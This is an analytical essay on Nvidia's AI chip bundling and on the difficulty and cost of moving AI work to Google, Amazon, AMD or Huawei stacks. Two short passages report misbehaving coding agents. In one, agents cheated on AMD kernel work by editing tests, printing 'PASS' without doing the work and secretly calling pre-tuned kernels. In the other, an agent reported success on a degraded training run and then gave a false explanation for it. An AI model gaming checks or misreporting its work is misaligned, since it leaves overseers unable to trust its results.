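Annabelle Gawer and Rebecca Henderson published a field study in 2007 of how Intel, the dominant maker of personal computer processors, treated companies that made complementary products. Intel needed these companies to invest in products that would make people want faster computers, and its managers believed it lacked the skills to make all of them itself. But the companies had reason to fear that Intel would wait until a product succeeded, then bring out its own version and squeeze their profits.

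Intel tried to reassure makers of complementary products by keeping the groups that promoted the whole computer platform apart from the divisions that had to make a profit in complementary markets. It also shared the technology for connecting devices to the computer, such as USB. The study supports the Chicago view that a dominant company often wants a healthy supply of complements. However, it relies heavily on statements from Intel's managers, who had an interest in appearing fair. It also concerns companies that added value to Intel's processors, not AMD, which made competing processors.

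Nvidia also treats the two groups differently. It contributes code to vLLM, which makes its GPUs more useful, but its announced NVLink Fusion partners do not include AMD.

### How well the assumptions fit AI chips

Customers use accelerators and their basic software in nearly fixed proportions, since every chip needs a driver and a set of kernels. Cournot's reasoning therefore applies well to free libraries. But Nvidia's chips aren't essential in the Chicago sense, because customers can turn to Google's or AMD's, even if they consider them inferior. The models of Whinston and of Choi and colleagues fit better, and in both, much depends on whether the excluded complement would also have worked with rival chips. AMD loses nothing if Nvidia displaces the developer of a library that runs only on CUDA, but it may find its own systems harder to sell if Nvidia displaces a maker of network switches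 that work with any accelerator.

Scale probably does more than free pricing to keep rivals' software behind, because AMD can also give its software away and recover the cost from chips. Spending $1 billion a year on libraries would take about 0.2% of Nvidia's data center revenue, which reached an annual rate of about $430 billion in the quarter to October 2026. For a company with AMD's 2024 accelerator sales of $5 billion, it would take 20%.

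Shortages change these results. If the chip maker in Cournot's example can produce only 30 chips, buyers will pay 70 for a system whether one company or two supply the parts. Making the software free then doesn't lower the price of a system and only moves the library owner's share to the chip maker. Shortages also leave rivals with more customers than the models assume, because some buyers cannot get the leading chip. But a chip maker with a waiting list could favor customers who also buy its networking hardware, which would work like a tie even without a contract.

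Formal models of AI markets tend to leave out chip makers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a company that owns a large AI model and two competing companies that pay to adapt it with their own data. Cheaper computing raises consumers' gains and the model owner's profit but can reduce the two competitors' profits. Policies that push down the competitors' prices help consumers only when the cost of computing or preparing data is high. When those costs are low, the harm from weaker incentives to improve the product outweighs the benefit of lower prices. The paper treats the cost of computing as given and includes no chip maker, so it applies to bundling only indirectly. If a bundle makes computing cheaper, the companies that build AI products may not benefit.

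The biggest difference between these models and the AI chip market is that the market has large buyers. In Nalebuff's example, an entrant competing with a bundle priced at 1 would earn 0.052 less than its entry cost. If it entered anyway, buyers as a group would gain about 0.099, so they could cover the shortfall and still benefit. Thousands of small buyers would struggle to organize this, since each would rather let the others pay. A hyperscaler can fund a new chip alone by designing its own accelerator, as Google and Amazon have. Smaller buyers benefit from such a chip only if its owner rents or sells it to them, or if Nvidia responds by lowering its prices for everyone.

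## How hard is it to move AI work to another maker's chips?

The difficulty depends mostly on how much of a program someone has written or tuned for a particular chip. A researcher can move a small PyTorch project from an Nvidia GPU to a Google TPU in a few hours, with a coding agent doing most of the work. A company that serves a very large model to many users may need weeks of specialist work for each new model, and its service may still run slower than it did on Nvidia's chips.

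### Translation layers, portable compilers and PyTorch support

A translation layer lets a program written for CUDA run on another maker's chip. AMD's HIP works on source code. Its functions match CUDA's almost one for one, so a tool can replace each CUDA call with its HIP equivalent, and AMD's compiler can then build the program. Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker, has a similar system called MUSA. ZLUDA instead translates the compiled program, a practice Nvidia's license restricts. A translated kernel does the same calculation as the original, but it keeps the tile sizes and memory patterns chosen for an Nvidia chip, so it may need retuning.

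Portable compilers make it easier to move AI work between makers' chips. In Triton, an open-source language from OpenAI, a programmer writes the operations for one tile of a matrix, and the compiler works out how to divide the work among the chip's circuits. The same Triton code can run on Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. XLA, Google's compiler, takes a model's whole sequence of operations, combines steps where it can, and produces code for a TPU or a GPU.

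The third way is to make PyTorch itself support the chip. Google's older system, PyTorch/XLA, collects operations and compiles them in groups. TorchTPU, which Google and Meta released as open source in October 2026, treats a TPU as an ordinary PyTorch device and runs each operation immediately unless the developer asks for compilation. TorchTPU still uses XLA underneath, along with kernels hand-tuned for TPUs, according to *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Developers can keep their model code, but engineers still have to write those kernels.

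### Ordinary PyTorch programs

Moving ordinary PyTorch code mostly means removing assumptions about Nvidia hardware. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) collected 148 research projects and had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, move ten of them from an Nvidia L4, a modest data center GPU, to a single TPU. Eight of the ten kept the behavior that mattered to the project. In the median project, the agent changed seven or eight files, added about 130 lines of code, worked for just under two hours and cost $9.74 in fees.

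Moving the projects took repeated attempts, and people had to step in 2.4 times per project on average. Of 70 attempts, 53 failed, and 26 of those failures produced no error message. The most common cause was that PyTorch/XLA compiles a program for data of an exact size, so it may recompile repeatedly if the sizes keep changing. The results are still correct, but each step can take tens of times longer.

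Nine of the ported projects finished a full run on the TPU. Five cost less to run there than on the GPU and four cost more. The costs ranged from about half the GPU's cost to 3.6 times as much. In a separate test, a small language model trained in 1.98 hours with TorchTPU, 2.44 hours with PyTorch/XLA on the TPU, and 3.68 hours on the GPU. The TorchTPU run cost 25% less than the GPU run, and its accuracy was 0.16 percentage points lower. The two TPU runs used different versions of PyTorch, so TorchTPU may not be the only reason for the speedup over PyTorch/XLA.

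These were favorable cases, because Sun and colleagues chose projects that fit on one 16-gigabyte chip and preferred those without obvious obstacles such as outdated software. Only seven of the 148 projects came with tests written by their developers. A company porting a project without tests would have to build its own way of checking that the program still works.

### Custom kernels and the agents that write them

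A company with its own CUDA kernels has to translate or rewrite each one and then tune it for the new chip. It may have to repeat this work for later chips. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) report in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that AMD's newest accelerator, the MI455X, has a completely different instruction set from its predecessor, the MI355X, while Nvidia's Rubin closely resembles Blackwell. A customer that tuned its kernels for the MI355X would therefore have more to redo when upgrading than one that stayed with Nvidia.

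Missing kernels are a problem on Nvidia's older chips too. Hopper GPUs serve the Chinese model Kimi K3 badly because nobody has written the kernels the model needs on those chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*. Part of the performance gap between two chips therefore comes from how much work engineers have put into each chip's software rather than the hardware.

Coding agents could close such gaps cheaply, and there is good evidence that they can write fast kernels. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents write kernels for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, with no handwritten CUDA code. Their kernel for one mixture-of-experts step ran 1.71 times as fast as the version in FlashInfer, an open-source library of inference kernels. It also beat the best entry in a contest category where people worked with agents.

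But that result helps Nvidia, as does much of the other research. *Omokage* (2026) tested 28 models on converting 30 ordinary C programs to CUDA. The agents made poor use of profilers. Given a profiler, Claude Opus 5.5 made 9 of 29 kernels faster and 9 slower. Huawei built *CANN Bench* (2026), which has 1,060 test cases for its Ascend chips, because existing tests covered almost only CUDA and Triton.

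The best evidence of agents moving work away from Nvidia concerns AMD. AMD publishes the source code of its compiler and most of its kernels, so an agent can read and change them. Shan and colleagues report that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, used Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference software running on AMD chips. AMD's own kernel-writing agent, GEAK, sped up one complete inference workload by about 22%, but its gains on mixture-of-experts kernels stalled at around 10%.

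AMD also had to stop agents from cheating by editing the tests, printing "PASS" without doing the work, and secretly calling a library kernel that engineers had already tuned. Every agent needs GPUs to test its code on, and AMD's developers have less than a tenth of the stable computing capacity that Nvidia's have. As agents write more of the code, a shortage of test machines may hold AMD back more than a shortage of engineers.

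### Training on many chips

Distributed training also needs code to divide work among chips and combine the results. Small differences in this code can change what the model learns without stopping the program. In one test, Sun and colleagues asked the agent to spread a training job over four TPU chips. The program finished normally and the agent reported success, but accuracy was 84.89%, compared with 86.53% on the GPU.

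The likely cause was gradient clipping. A gradient is the set of changes to the model's parameters calculated from the training data, and clipping shrinks any gradient above a fixed size so that a few odd examples can't disrupt training. The GPU averaged the gradients of all 32 examples in a step and then clipped the result. On the TPU, each chip clipped the gradient of its own eight examples before the chips averaged them.

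The order of clipping and averaging can change whether a parameter goes up or down. Suppose the model has one parameter, the limit is 1, and the four chips calculate changes of 4, −1, −1 and −1. The average is 0.25, which is under the limit, so the parameter goes up by an amount proportional to 0.25. If each chip clips first, the changes become 1, −1, −1 and −1, which average −0.5, so the parameter goes down.

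When the researchers asked the agent to explain the lower accuracy, it blamed the TPU's low-precision arithmetic. That was wrong, since a single TPU chip with the same arithmetic had reached 86.54%. The GPU run that exposed the fault cost about $1. A team moving a training run that costs millions of dollars can't repeat the whole run as a check, so it has to compare short stretches, which may not reveal every difference.

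Four chips are far fewer than the thousands used to train a leading model, and large developers rarely publish what moving to another maker's chips cost them. Such a move is clearly possible, since Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, mainly for training, according to Ibarra and colleagues. AMD's MLPerf results suggest that the loss of speed can be small when the chip maker does the tuning. A company with an unusual model and no help from the chip maker will probably lose more.

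### Serving a large model on Huawei's chips

The most detailed public account of moving a demanding inference service covers a single deployment. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, on one machine with 16 Huawei Ascend 910 chips. Huawei's libraries replaced CUDA's, and a plugin connected them to vLLM. The first version, compressed to about 300 gigabytes, graded answers from twenty other models, each of which had answered tens of thousands of questions about values and safety. The second version could also read images and took up about 540 gigabytes.

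Yu had to apply twelve patches to the plugin before the models would start and give correct answers. Most of the trouble came from combinations of features. The model's design allows each layer to be split among at most eight chips, so to use all 16 for the image version, Yu put half the layers on each of two groups of eight. The plugin's developers had tested text models without dividing the layers this way. When the layers were divided, the software wrongly merged several streams of data as they passed between the groups, which corrupted the answers without causing an error.

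Other problems remained after the patches:

- Yu turned off two features that speed up communication between chips, because they failed with images. The safest setup also did without speculative decoding, the draft-and-check method that helps make Nemotron fast.
- Under sustained load, some kernels tried to read memory addresses that didn't exist, and the service crashed. The fault lay inside Huawei's compiled kernels, where Yu could not trace it, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.
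- Total output peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six, output fell and each stream ran at about a fifth of its former speed.

Both services eventually worked. The image model scored 48.0% on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, at least matching its score in its original software. Yu concludes that engineering work, not hardware, dominates the cost of owning such a system.

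Yu tested one machine, one family of chips and one version of the plugin, and later releases have probably fixed some of the faults. Yu chose models that strain the software and ran no matching test on Nvidia GPUs, so the results don't show how much the move slowed the models. The study also doesn't report how many hours of work the move took.

AMD has had the same kind of trouble combining techniques. Shan and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 scored almost zero on a school mathematics test when one method of dividing work among GPUs was used together with separate machines for reading prompts and writing answers. It scored over 95% without that method. AMD fixed the fault, but at one load the model still scored about 80% instead of 94%.

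### Who writes the code for each chip

Someone has to do this work for every chip and every new model. There is a public record of who does it for llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on people's own computers. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examines 7,681 code changes that the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. By the end of that period, llama.cpp had separate code for 17 kinds of chip or chip interface. About 800 changes were to the CUDA code, 420 to Apple's, 280 to Intel's and 130 to Huawei's.

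The project's core team and outside contributors wrote most of the changes to its CUDA code, and Nvidia's engineers wrote a minority. The most active individual was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. AMD and Moore Threads reuse this code by adding small files that replace CUDA's function calls with their own when the program compiles, so each improvement to the CUDA code reaches their chips with little extra work.

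Nvidia has become the main corporate contributor to the Vulkan code, which is meant to run on any maker's GPU. Its share of the changes rose from almost none before late 2024 to about half by 2026. One of its changes speeds up the code using a feature that only Nvidia's chips have. Other makers' GPUs can still run the code, but without that speedup. Another developer immediately asked whether a version for all makers could follow.

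These counts give a one-line fix the same weight as a major rewrite, and Lee and colleagues had to infer many contributors' employers from email addresses and profiles. The project also mainly serves personal computers, where Apple and Intel are stronger than in data centers. Even so, control of llama.cpp may soon matter to Nvidia's rivals. Its core team joined Hugging Face in February 2026, so if Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it will employ the people who decide which of AMD's and Huawei's changes to accept.

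### What a token costs on each maker's chips

Code moved to another maker's chips can work but still run too slowly to be worth using, which is the main objection to claims that Nvidia has lost its software advantage. The best public test of this objection is InferenceX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs on several makers' chips. It measures how many tokens each chip produces at a given speed per user, then divides the chip's estimated hourly cost by that output to get a cost per token.

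According to SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar*, a very large buyer pays $1.73 an hour to own and run Nvidia's B200 and $1.50 for AMD's MI355X. The MI355X therefore has to reach 87% of the B200's output to match its cost per unit of output. The table combines Ibarra and colleagues' figures for Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, with AMD figures from SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* and *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*.

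| Model and work | Tokens a second per user | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia B300 | Rival chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B, long prompts | 100 | $0.222 | $0.276 | Google Ironwood, $0.181 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, coding agents | 50 | about $0.007 | $0.011 | AMD MI355X, $0.018 |
| MiniMax M3, long prompts | 200 | about $0.130 | $0.156 | AMD MI355X, $0.402 |

All prices are per million tokens. The coding-agent prices are low because agents resend nearly the same text at every step, and the chips can reuse cached results for most of it.

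Google's Ironwood had the strongest result of any rival chip. At a slower 20 tokens a second per user, it produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200. Its raw output was only 5% higher, so most of the advantage came from a lower hourly cost, which works out at about $1.21 for an outside customer.

Some conditions of the comparison favored Google. Both chips used eight-bit numbers, but Nvidia's B200 can also calculate with four-bit numbers, which Google's Ironwood cannot, and Nvidia leads when the B200 uses them. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack, with separate GPUs for prompts and answers, performed about 30% better per dollar than Ironwood at moderate response times. The software was still in private testing, and Google's engineers and their partners had spent hundreds of hours tuning it for this one model.

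Some models would need more work than others. Ironwood multiplies matrices on a grid of 256 by 256 cells and fills any unused cells with zeros. Meta's Llama 3 8B splits part of its work into pieces 128 wide, so those steps can use at most half of the grid. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses pieces 64 wide and can fill only a quarter. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a model that suits the grid takes weeks to tune, while one that doesn't needs new kernels to perform competitively. Nvidia's GPUs work on smaller tiles and lose almost nothing, so developers who design a model on them have no reason to notice that these widths will make it harder to move.

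How AMD's chips compare with Nvidia's varies by model. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) found that on DeepSeek V4 Pro, AMD's MI355X running the serving program SGLang matched the cost of Nvidia's B200 running vLLM until August 21, 2026, when improvements to vLLM put Nvidia ahead. On Qwen3.5, Nvidia's chips did over 20 times better at 90 tokens a second per user. On GLM 5.3 at 150 tokens a second, Nvidia's chips would have been cheaper per token even if AMD's had been free, because a data center still has to pay to house and power them.

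AMD's chips do better with ATOM, the company's own serving software, and on Kimi K3 they beat Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 over part of the range. But ATOM lacks many features, and few AI developers use it in production. Most developers would have to wait for AMD to add its improvements to vLLM or SGLang.

In *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance*, AMD objects that Nvidia advertised a benchmark with four-bit numbers and aggressive speculative decoding, both of which favor Nvidia. AMD says the MI355X was cheaper than the GB300 when serving many users at once with eight-bit numbers and no speculative decoding. That is a fair point about the chips, but customers who can use the faster methods will usually want to.

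The numbers also go out of date within weeks. In October, the cost of running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell by 40% on AMD's MI355X and by 56% on Nvidia's B300, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*. AMD's tuning agents take their targets from InferenceX, so performance may improve faster on the benchmark's models than on a customer's own. A company considering a move needs to test its own model at the speed its users expect.

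### When moving pays

Suppose porting costs $30 million, and a rival's chips do the same work for 20% less. Over three years, a firm that spends $10 million a year on computing would save $6 million by moving, which wouldn't cover the cost of porting. A firm that spends $1 billion a year would save $600 million, far more than porting costs. The break-even point is $50 million a year, because 20% of that over three years is $30 million.

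The result is very sensitive to speed. If the ported software runs at only 90% of the expected speed, the firm needs more chips, and the cost of the work rises from 80% of the old bill to 89%. The break-even point then rises to $90 million a year. At 80% of the expected speed the saving disappears, and at 75% the larger firm would pay $67 million a year more than if it had kept its old chips.

Porting is rarely a one-time expense. Yu had to patch, tune and test again with each new version of the software. If upkeep costs $10 million a year, the firm spends a total of $60 million over three years, and the break-even point doubles to $100 million a year.

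Coding agents, by contrast, make porting cheaper. If they cut its cost to $3 million and upkeep is negligible, a firm that spends $5 million a year breaks even, and the firm that spends $10 million comes out $3 million ahead. Those costs are plausible today for ordinary PyTorch code, but much less so for a large inference service, where most of the cost lies in finding silent errors and recovering lost speed.

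The larger firm may not have to move, since it can ask Nvidia to match the rival's price. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it could cut its price by 20% and still have a margin of about 69%. The smaller firm lacks this bargaining power because Nvidia can also work out that leaving would cost the firm more than it would save.

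## What stacks do Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei offer?

A company that moves off Nvidia's chips usually adopts much of another maker's stack. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all offer stacks, but they earn their money in different ways, which affects how much of each stack a customer has to accept.

### Google

Google's accelerators are TPUs, and the eighth generation has separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i). Google also designs the links between them. In the systems it has built for training, each TPU connects directly to its neighbors in a grid, and optical switches can change how blocks of the grid connect. Thousands of chips can share fast links this way, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack, but data for a distant chip has to pass through other chips on the way.

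TPU users can write programs in JAX, Google's framework, and let the XLA compiler generate most of the kernels. JAX and XLA are open source and also work with Nvidia's GPUs, so a team that writes in JAX can switch from Google's chips more easily than a team with its own CUDA kernels can switch from Nvidia's.

Most developers prefer PyTorch, though. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, recalled in October that people had once expected TensorFlow, an older Google framework, to dominate AI (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). Google could rent TPUs to JAX users without supporting PyTorch well, but it needs good PyTorch support to sell them widely, which helps explain its work on TorchTPU with Meta.

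Google's main models, the Gemini family, are closed. Customers use them over the internet, and the price includes the cost of running them on TPUs. Gemma, a family of smaller open-weight models, also runs on other makers' chips.

For years, outside customers could use TPUs only by renting them in Google's cloud. That began to change in 2026 (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). TPUs now run in Meta's own data centers (Tom's Hardware, *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*). Parekh (2026), in *AI: Google's TPU Moment*, reports that Oracle will rent out the 8t and 8i TPUs from 2027, the first large cloud company besides Google to do so, and that OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs.

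Anthropic is the biggest outside customer for Google's chips. Using Anthropic's filing to go public, Parekh puts its spending on them at about $400 billion, half of all its computing commitments. That total includes $161.2 billion that Anthropic has committed to five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom. Another $114.5 billion goes to Google Cloud, but the filing doesn't give the share for TPUs. The remaining $125 billion to $150 billion is Anthropic's estimate of what it could spend from 2028 to 2031.

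Google also guarantees some customers' rent. A landlord may doubt that a small cloud company leasing a data center for TPUs can pay for many years, so Google promises to pay if the company doesn't. These guarantees had reached $44 billion by July 2026, up from $6.5 billion the previous September, according to *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026). They cost Google little unless tenants fail to pay. Nvidia does the same on a larger scale. Parekh reports that it agreed to provide over $100 billion in credit support for an OpenAI data center built entirely on its chips.

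Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said in September that Google's TPU business was more than twice the size of the next hyperscaler's chip business, according to the Korean report *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배* (정, 2026). The report also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of $84 billion in direct TPU sales in 2027. Nvidia's data center business now has that much revenue in about ten weeks.

Selling TPUs helps companies that compete with Gemini, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but Google evidently thinks the sales are worth it. Larger volumes spread the cost of designing each generation over more chips, and outside engineers who tune software for TPUs improve it for all TPU users.

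Google bundles its hardware more tightly than Nvidia does. Nvidia also sells boards of GPUs for other companies' servers, while Google sells "a combination of hardware, system software, compilers", as Kurian says in Haranas (2026), *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent*. Google ties its software to its chips less tightly than Nvidia does, because JAX and XLA also run on Nvidia's GPUs and Google has no license like CUDA's that restricts them to TPUs.

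### Amazon

Amazon Web Services, or AWS, is Amazon's cloud division. Its accelerators are called Trainium, and its own links, NeuronLink, connect them.

AWS doesn't need to make a profit on the chips themselves. Suppose a cloud company rents out an accelerator for $50,000 over its life and spends $10,000 to house and power it. If it buys the accelerator from Nvidia for $30,000, it keeps $10,000. If it makes an equally good one for $10,000, it keeps $30,000, or it can cut the rent by $10,000 and still keep $20,000. Saving $20,000 per chip would cover a $2 billion design cost after 100,000 chips.

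Amazon is far past that scale. In February 2026 it said it had received 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, fewer than the 2 to 3 million that You et al. had estimated. In his 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy expected Trainium to save the company tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending. He also wrote that Trainium2 gave about 30% better performance for its price than comparable GPUs, which he didn't name.

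Neuron is Amazon's software for programming its Trainium AI chips. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) describes two ways of using the chips. In "hard mode", engineers schedule each operation and manage the chip's memory themselves, which suits Anthropic and OpenAI because they spend enough on computing to care about the last few percent of speed. In "easy mode", Amazon's software converts a PyTorch program automatically, but the result may run less efficiently.

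Reactor, a startup that sells AI infrastructure, began moving a model to Trainium in March 2026. With help from a few Amazon employees and many coding agents, it had the model running within a couple of months. It still does most of its work on Nvidia's chips. Amazon has also agreed to pay $7.5 billion for most of the technology and staff of Decart AI, which makes tools for moving software between chips.

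Amazon's older Nova models are closed, and customers use them through AWS. On December 1, 2026, the company released Ergo, its first open-weight model. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion for each token (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon Unveils Ergo*). At that size, a business that wants to run Ergo itself needs several accelerators.

Amazon's Ergo is a much stronger coding model than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (2026) reports that Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 3.7%. Amazon ran this test itself, but an independent leaderboard for office automation shows a similar gap, 70.0 to 3.0. The comparison leaves out Nvidia's newer Nemotron 3.5 models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, beat Ergo on both tests.

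Anyone can serve Ergo with vLLM or SGLang, but Amazon tuned the model for its own chips. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), reports that Ergo generates more than 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 and about 2,200 in a "turbo mode". That mode needs a new inference chip, Trainium3SR, which Amazon offers only as a limited preview, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights* (2026). Customers can therefore run the model elsewhere but need Amazon for its highest speed. Nemotron and NVFP4 work in much the same way, except that customers can buy Nvidia's chips and cannot yet buy Trainium.

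Customers will be able to buy Amazon's Trainium chips for use outside AWS from late 2027. On Amazon's October earnings call, Jassy said that customers had kept asking for this, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report on the call. TechSpot reports that the first products will be complete systems. It cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of $20,000 to $25,000 for a Trainium3 chip, compared with about $53,000 for a comparable Nvidia chip. On purchase price alone, Trainium3 would be the better buy if it did more than about half as much work as the Nvidia chip.

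Trainium's main users are very large. Amazon said in its first-quarter results that OpenAI would use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity from 2027 and that Anthropic would get up to 5 gigawatts. Many smaller customers use the chips through Bedrock, AWS's service for running models over the internet, without knowing it. Jassy wrote that Trainium runs most of Bedrock's inference.

Bedrock also makes Amazon's bundle looser at the model layer than elsewhere. It offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot, SpaceXAI and Z.ai, according to Amazon's third-quarter results (2026), and AWS still rents out Nvidia's GPUs. A Bedrock customer can change models easily, without rewriting kernels. Leaving AWS itself would be harder, because the customer keeps its data and other programs there. For now, Amazon's chips are more tightly bundled than Nvidia's, since customers can't buy them, but Amazon offers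 a wider choice of models than any chip maker selling only its own.

### AMD

AMD sells accelerators to other companies' data centers, as Nvidia does, and has no large cloud business through which to recover its costs. Its newest accelerator is the MI455X. AMD's counterpart to CUDA is ROCm, a mostly open-source software stack that includes HIP. Above ROCm, AMD relies on PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang.

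Portable software favors a company with few customers. If all code ran equally well on AMD's and Nvidia's chips, both companies would risk losing customers, but Nvidia would have about twenty times as much revenue to lose, based on 2024 sales. AMD's openness therefore serves its commercial interest, and the company might become less open if it ever led the market.

AMD has copied one part of Nvidia's approach by selling a complete rack, Helios. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that Helios contains 72 MI455X GPUs, AMD's own EPYC processors and 31 terabytes of fast memory, and costs $5 million to $5.5 million. That is about $70,000 to $76,000 per GPU, including the rest of the rack. Helios has about 50% more GPU memory than the Vera Rubin NVL72, so a given model needs fewer chips. AMD said in July that Helios was in full production and would ship within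 months (The Straits Times, 2026, *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*). Microsoft is among the first to deploy it (Singal, 2026, *Helios marks AMD's biggest AI infrastructure push yet*).

Buyers of AMD's Helios rack have to use AMD's GPUs and CPUs together, so the rack is about as tightly bundled as Nvidia's. Its links are more open because they run over Ethernet switches. AMD also sells boards of eight GPUs for ordinary servers.

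Of these companies, AMD relies least on its own models. It has trained a few small language models, such as Instella, on its own GPUs and published the weights, data and code. These models serve mainly to show researchers that training on ROCm works. None of them competes with Nemotron or Ergo, so AMD's customers run other developers' models.

AMD has offered its largest customers warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a fixed price. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators, and AMD gave it a warrant for up to 160 million shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the right to buy them in stages, as it deploys more chips and AMD's share price rises. The last stage requires a share price of $600. AMD also gave Meta a warrant.

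*AMD Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion In Stock* (Scott, 2026) valued each warrant at roughly $72.6 billion in November 2026. That figure counts all the shares at the share price at the time, about $454, although OpenAI cannot yet have earned the last of them. If the price reached $600, the full warrant would be worth $96 billion.

Spread over 6 gigawatts, $72.6 billion is about $12 billion a gigawatt, or 30% of the $40 billion that Nvidia expects to earn per gigawatt of Vera Rubin. The warrant therefore resembles a very large discount, which AMD's shareholders pay for by owning a smaller part of the company. Unlike an ordinary discount, the warrant varies in value with how much OpenAI buys and with AMD's share price. Economists worry about similar loyalty discounts when a dominant company offers them, though AMD is far from dominant. Because OpenAI gains if other customers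 buy AMD chips and push up the share price, it has a reason to improve the software those customers use.

Anthropic has also signed up for 2 gigawatts of AMD's chips in a deal that includes a possible equity investment of up to $5 billion, according to *AMD And Anthropic Strike Huge 2-Gigawatt MI450 Chip Deal* (Lilly, 2026). AMD's bundle has the loosest software ties of the five. The deals suggest that this openness alone hasn't been enough to win the largest buyers.

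### Huawei

Huawei makes Ascend accelerators. Export controls limit the chip-making technology it can use, so it tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting many more of them. "Supernode" is its term for a group of chips that share one fast network and one set of memory addresses. Its Lingqu links (UnifiedBus in English) can connect up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026* (2026).

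The version Huawei exhibited in July had 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets. Its peak speed is 2 million trillion four-bit operations a second, as 李 (2026) reports in *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套*. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 does about 2.5 million trillion in training, so Huawei needs 16 cabinets to approach the speed of one Nvidia rack, and its system takes more space, power and cabling. But all 1,024 chips share fast links, so they can divide a large model without sending much data over a slower network.

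Huawei said in September that it had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes built from the older Ascend 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has the full 384 chips, that is more than 384,000 accelerators. The buyers include internet companies, telecom operators, banks and hospitals. Huawei Cloud also began renting Ascend 950 computing to foreign customers on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

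Huawei's software has the same layers as Nvidia's. CANN does the work of CUDA and its libraries, and MindSpore is Huawei's own framework, though many customers use PyTorch through an adapter instead. In 2025 Huawei opened CANN's source code, along with more of the software it sells under the "Mind" name. For the compiler, it promised only open interfaces. It has also published the weights of some of its Pangu models.

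Opening CANN's code lets outside engineers improve the kernels for Ascend. By July 2026 the project had over 12.4 million lines of code and more than 3,500 monthly active developers, according to 凤凰网科技. That developer count is far smaller than Nvidia's count for CUDA, though Huawei's covers only active members of one open-source community.

There is more evidence of leading Chinese models running on Ascend than of developers training them on it. DeepSeek V4 Flash runs on it, as Yu's deployment showed, though not smoothly. Huawei trained its Pangu models on Ascend, and Z.ai said in January 2026 that it had used Ascend chips and MindSpore to train GLM-Image, an image generator. Huawei says its 384-chip supernode is the only Chinese one on which anyone has trained a state-of-the-art model. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend, met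 persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia's chips for training while using Huawei's for inference.

On paper, Huawei's software is less restrictive than Nvidia's, and its hardware is about as tightly integrated. The practical effect depends on what else a Chinese customer can buy. A company that can't get enough Nvidia chips may have to accept Huawei's system whatever its terms. But Huawei's local competitors Baidu and Alibaba showed supernodes with their own chips at the same exhibition in July, and customers who write in PyTorch can make these suppliers compete for their business.

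### The bundles side by side

OpenAI and Anthropic are large customers of Google, Amazon and AMD, and both also use Nvidia's chips. Parekh cites a statement by Huang that OpenAI had committed about $600 billion to Nvidia servers through 2030. Much of the demand for alternative stacks therefore comes from a few companies that can pay engineers to work with all of them. Their orders show that very large buyers can avoid depending on one supplier, but they are weaker evidence that an ordinary business could.

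| | Nvidia | Google | Amazon | AMD | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest accelerators | Rubin | TPU 8t and 8i | Trainium3 and 3SR | MI455X | Ascend 950 |
| Fast links | NVLink | Google's own, with optical switches | NeuronLink, with NVLink Fusion support planned | UALink over Ethernet | UnifiedBus |
| Libraries and compiler | CUDA, partly open source | XLA, open source | Neuron | ROCm, mostly open source | CANN, mostly open source |
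| Main frameworks | PyTorch | JAX and PyTorch | PyTorch and JAX | PyTorch | MindSpore and PyTorch |
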